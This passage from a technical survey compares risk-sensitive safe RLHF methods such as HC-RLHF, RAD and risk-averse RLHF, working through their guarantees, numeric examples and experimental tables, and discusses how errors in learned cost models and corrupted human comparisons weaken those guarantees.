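$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{the method returns a model with }\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]>\tau\big)\le\delta .$$

The limit applies to the cost model's mean score. The confidence level covers epistemic uncertainty about that mean and does not bound the worst replies. With 4,000 held-out prompts and $\delta=10\%$, a typical sample from the model with 2% severe replies gives an upper bound of about −0.06 on the mean, so that model passes.

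Training is stricter than the final test. It requires the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay within the limit. With a batch of 128, the multiple is about 0.5, so the same model would score 2.7 and fail. This requirement discourages widely spread scores, but the multiple shrinks as the batch and the held-out set grow.

The theorem also assumes that the sample mean follows a bell curve, an assumption that is least accurate when harm is rare and severe. Suppose harmless replies score −0.1 and one reply in 4,000 scores 500. The true mean is above zero, but 4,000 samples have a 37% chance of containing no severe reply, in which case the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range of scores. Either way, the guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training.

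In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, the failure rate would be below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the 10% target. In one training run each with a larger model and limits of −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met the limits and Safe RLHF did not.

### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, normally the one from which training starts. The comparison is called first-order stochastic dominance. The new model's costs are at least as good if

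$$F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(u)\le F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(u)\quad\text{for every }u ,$$

so that no quantile is higher than before. Equivalently, the chance of exceeding any given cost is no higher than before. This implies that the mean, the VaR and every spectral risk measure are no worse either, so nobody has to choose $\alpha$. It is a relative standard, however, and a harmful reference model sets a low bar.

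The method, risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD), trains with a weaker condition:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(u)-F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(u)\big)^+du\ \ge\ \kappa .$$

The weights $w$ can emphasise the tail, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement, set to 10 in the experiments. The condition counts only improvements, so a model can meet it even if some quantiles get worse. Suppose every reply from the reference model scores 0, while the new model scores −12 on 90% of replies and 100 on the rest. The total improvement is 10.8, which exceeds $\kappa$, even though the scores of the worst tenth of replies have risen from 0 to 100.

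A matching limit on the mean would reject that model, because its mean has fallen by only 0.8. In general, the total improvement minus the total worsening equals the fall in the mean. Any model that lowers the mean by $\kappa$ therefore meets the RAD condition with equal weights, but a model can meet that condition without lowering the mean by $\kappa$. The same holds for CVaR weights and a CVaR limit. Chittepu and colleagues therefore guarantee a lower spectral risk only if the worsening vanishes, which they say typically happens as training converges.

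To measure the improvement, RAD samples replies from both models, sorts each model's scores and pairs them in order. Each pair in which the new model's score is lower contributes the difference, and the other pairs contribute nothing. This is a problem in optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, except that RAD counts differences in only one direction instead of both. An added entropy term spreads each score over several partners, which makes the result smooth enough to differentiate. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these pairings by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table.

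The policy gradient then uses the adjusted reward

$$\tilde r(x,y)+\lambda\sum_i g_i\,\mathbf 1\{c(x,y)\le q_i\},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, $q_i$ is the new model's $i$-th cost quantile and $g_i$ is the gain from lowering it. A reply earns a bonus for every quantile that its score does not exceed. Above the highest quantile it earns none, whether its score is 50 or 5,000. If one of the new model's quantiles is higher than every quantile of the reference, its $g_i$ is zero, so the gradient does nothing to lower it.

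The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs per version. The safety labels in the table come from the cost model used in training. The last two columns are based on comparisons by a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which picked the less harmful of two replies to adversarial prompts from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Method | Safe replies | Wins against Safe RLHF | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
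| Starting model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The evidence is strongest for the power and exponential weights, which rise smoothly towards the tail. They reduced unsafe replies from 7% to about 4%, won clearly more often than they lost, and matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness. CVaR weights gave the clearest reduction in the tail average relative to Safe RLHF, but they raised the mean cost and reduced helpfulness. Equal weights brought no clear benefit, as expected, because they impose a looser condition than the average limit.

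### Training on the worst replies

Chaudhary and colleagues put CVaR in the objective instead of a constraint. Their risk-averse RLHF, described in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and tested on GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B, targets rare toxic or negative outputs. As Liu and colleagues restate it, the method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,y)\big)\big],$$

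where $G$ is the reward minus the drift penalty and CVaR here means the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$. The designer chooses $\alpha$ but never states how much harm is acceptable.

The formula computes the tail separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten always draws a reply with a harm of 10 and the others always draw harmless replies. The worst tenth of all replies then has an average harm of 10. But harm doesn't vary among replies to the same prompt, so the objective counts an average harm of 1 at every $\alpha$, the same as the ordinary mean. It limits the risk of sampling an unusually harmful reply to a given prompt, but misses prompts that reliably produce harmful replies. RAD pools the replies to all prompts before computing quantiles, so it can detect both problems.

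Risk-averse RLHF needs a new training run for each $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues instead make $\alpha$ an input, so a user can change it after training. A second network learns the tail threshold for each prompt and $\alpha$. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on replying to harmful questions and completing film reviews positively. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
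|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.1$ only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| $\alpha=0.9$ only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| $\alpha$ as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

One adjustable model does about as well as several specialised ones. But training only for the worst 10% scores about as well on harmlessness for the worst 80% as any other setting, so there is little reason on that measure to choose a less cautious one. Any loss from caution would appear in helpfulness, which this score doesn't measure. The reviews suggest a trade-off, but the results varied by about 0.25 between training runs.

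### The case for simpler methods

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, think the multiplier and the cost model need fixing before the choice of risk measure. They replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average is over its limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\big)^+ .$$

If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, they claim that a penalty of $\lambda\ge R/\epsilon$ keeps the violation within $\epsilon$. The bound should be $\lambda\ge 2R/\epsilon$, because two policies' rewards can differ by up to $2R$. In practice they choose a moderate $\lambda$ without reference to $R$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the trained model's violation stays within $\epsilon$.

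Their cost model makes more difference than their penalty. It is a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels that scores replies from 0 to 1. Because no score is negative, a harmless reply can no longer offset a harmful one. With a perfect classifier, the average score would be the share of unsafe replies, so limiting the average would limit the probability of an unsafe reply, which is a chance constraint. A mildly rude reply labeled unsafe would then count as much as instructions for a weapon.

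Human evaluators preferred this method's replies in about 60% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues had also tried classifier scores and found them much less effective at reducing harm than a cost model that also learned from rankings. The two tests used different classifiers and training rules, so they do not show which kind of score is better.

Adjusting the choice of replies after training is cheaper still. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged, sample several replies to each prompt and show the user the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. They set $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a given $\lambda$ is

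$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the value that just meets the limit. Each $\lambda$ has exactly one best policy, which removes the ties that made the ledge robot alternate between routes. Having a single best policy also weakens Pandit and colleagues' objection that multipliers meet the limit only on average over training.

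Suppose the reference model gives two replies equally often. One has a reward of 2 and a harm of 3, and the other has a reward of 1 and a harm of −1. With $\beta=1$ and a limit of zero, the search settles at $\lambda\approx0.52$. The model still gives the harmful reply a quarter of the time, because the other reply's negative harm score brings the average to zero.

On Llama-3.2-3B, choosing among sampled replies gave the best balance of the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. The learned scores changed with $\lambda$ as expected, while GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings of the chosen replies hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that both ratings reflect overall quality, since their correlation was 0.73. That can't be the whole explanation, because the harmlessness ratings rose with $\lambda$ for methods that steer the text word by word.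 Choosing by score may have selected replies that the cost model rates as safer but that are no less harmful.

### When the cost model is wrong

Every tail in this section is computed from learned scores, which can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' final cost model classified 85.8% of test replies correctly, so it was wrong about one in seven. If 10% of a model's replies were harmful and the cost model missed one in seven of those, training that removed every flagged reply would still leave about 1.5% of replies harmful, all with safe scores. No quantile of the scores would reveal these replies, and training could make them more common if they also scored well on helpfulness.

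A cost model can also rate safe replies as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues show that Safe RLHF's cost model did this with "social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it", apparently because of its vocabulary. They blame the rankings, arguing that $k$ replies yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons can push a safe reply's cost above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every comparison includes the labels of both replies, so the comparisons never outnumber the labels. Poor generalisation or noisy labels are more likely causes. The labels came from crowdworkers, who agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time.

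The worry about rankings applies better to HC-RLHF, RAD and the method that chooses among sampled replies, because all three train their cost models on rankings alone. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt leaves the rankings for that prompt unchanged. The rankings therefore don't determine where zero lies, or whether a score of 3 on one prompt is worse than a score of 2 on another. A limit of zero needs a meaningful zero point, and a worst tenth pooled across prompts needs scores that can be compared between prompts.

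Limits on the tail can also magnify errors. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study an attacker who flips some of the human comparisons while an agent learns to maximise CVaR. CVaR can give a bad episode up to $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight, so an error concentrated in the tail can grow by the same factor. In their bound on the total loss, moving from the mean to the worst hundredth multiplies the part due to ordinary noise by 10 and the part due to flipped comparisons by 100. The theory covers rewards that are linear in known features, so it describes a danger for language models but does not measure it.

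Independent checks are therefore stronger evidence than better scores from the model used in training. *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplied the human comparisons for several of these experiments, shows harm scores falling after Safe RLHF, but a learned cost model produced those scores. The drop to 2.45% harmful replies is stronger evidence because people labelled the replies. For RAD, the HarmBench comparisons are the independent check, and Liu and colleagues used a separate language model to rate safety. These checks count harmful replies or compare pairs, so they don't measure how severe the worst replies were, which is what tail methods are meant to reduce.

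All these language model experiments score single replies, and Dai and colleagues left even multi-turn conversation to later work. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about agents that browse the web or run code over many steps. For such an agent, the environment would add its own randomness, harm could build up over an episode, and the best next action could depend on how much of the budget remained.
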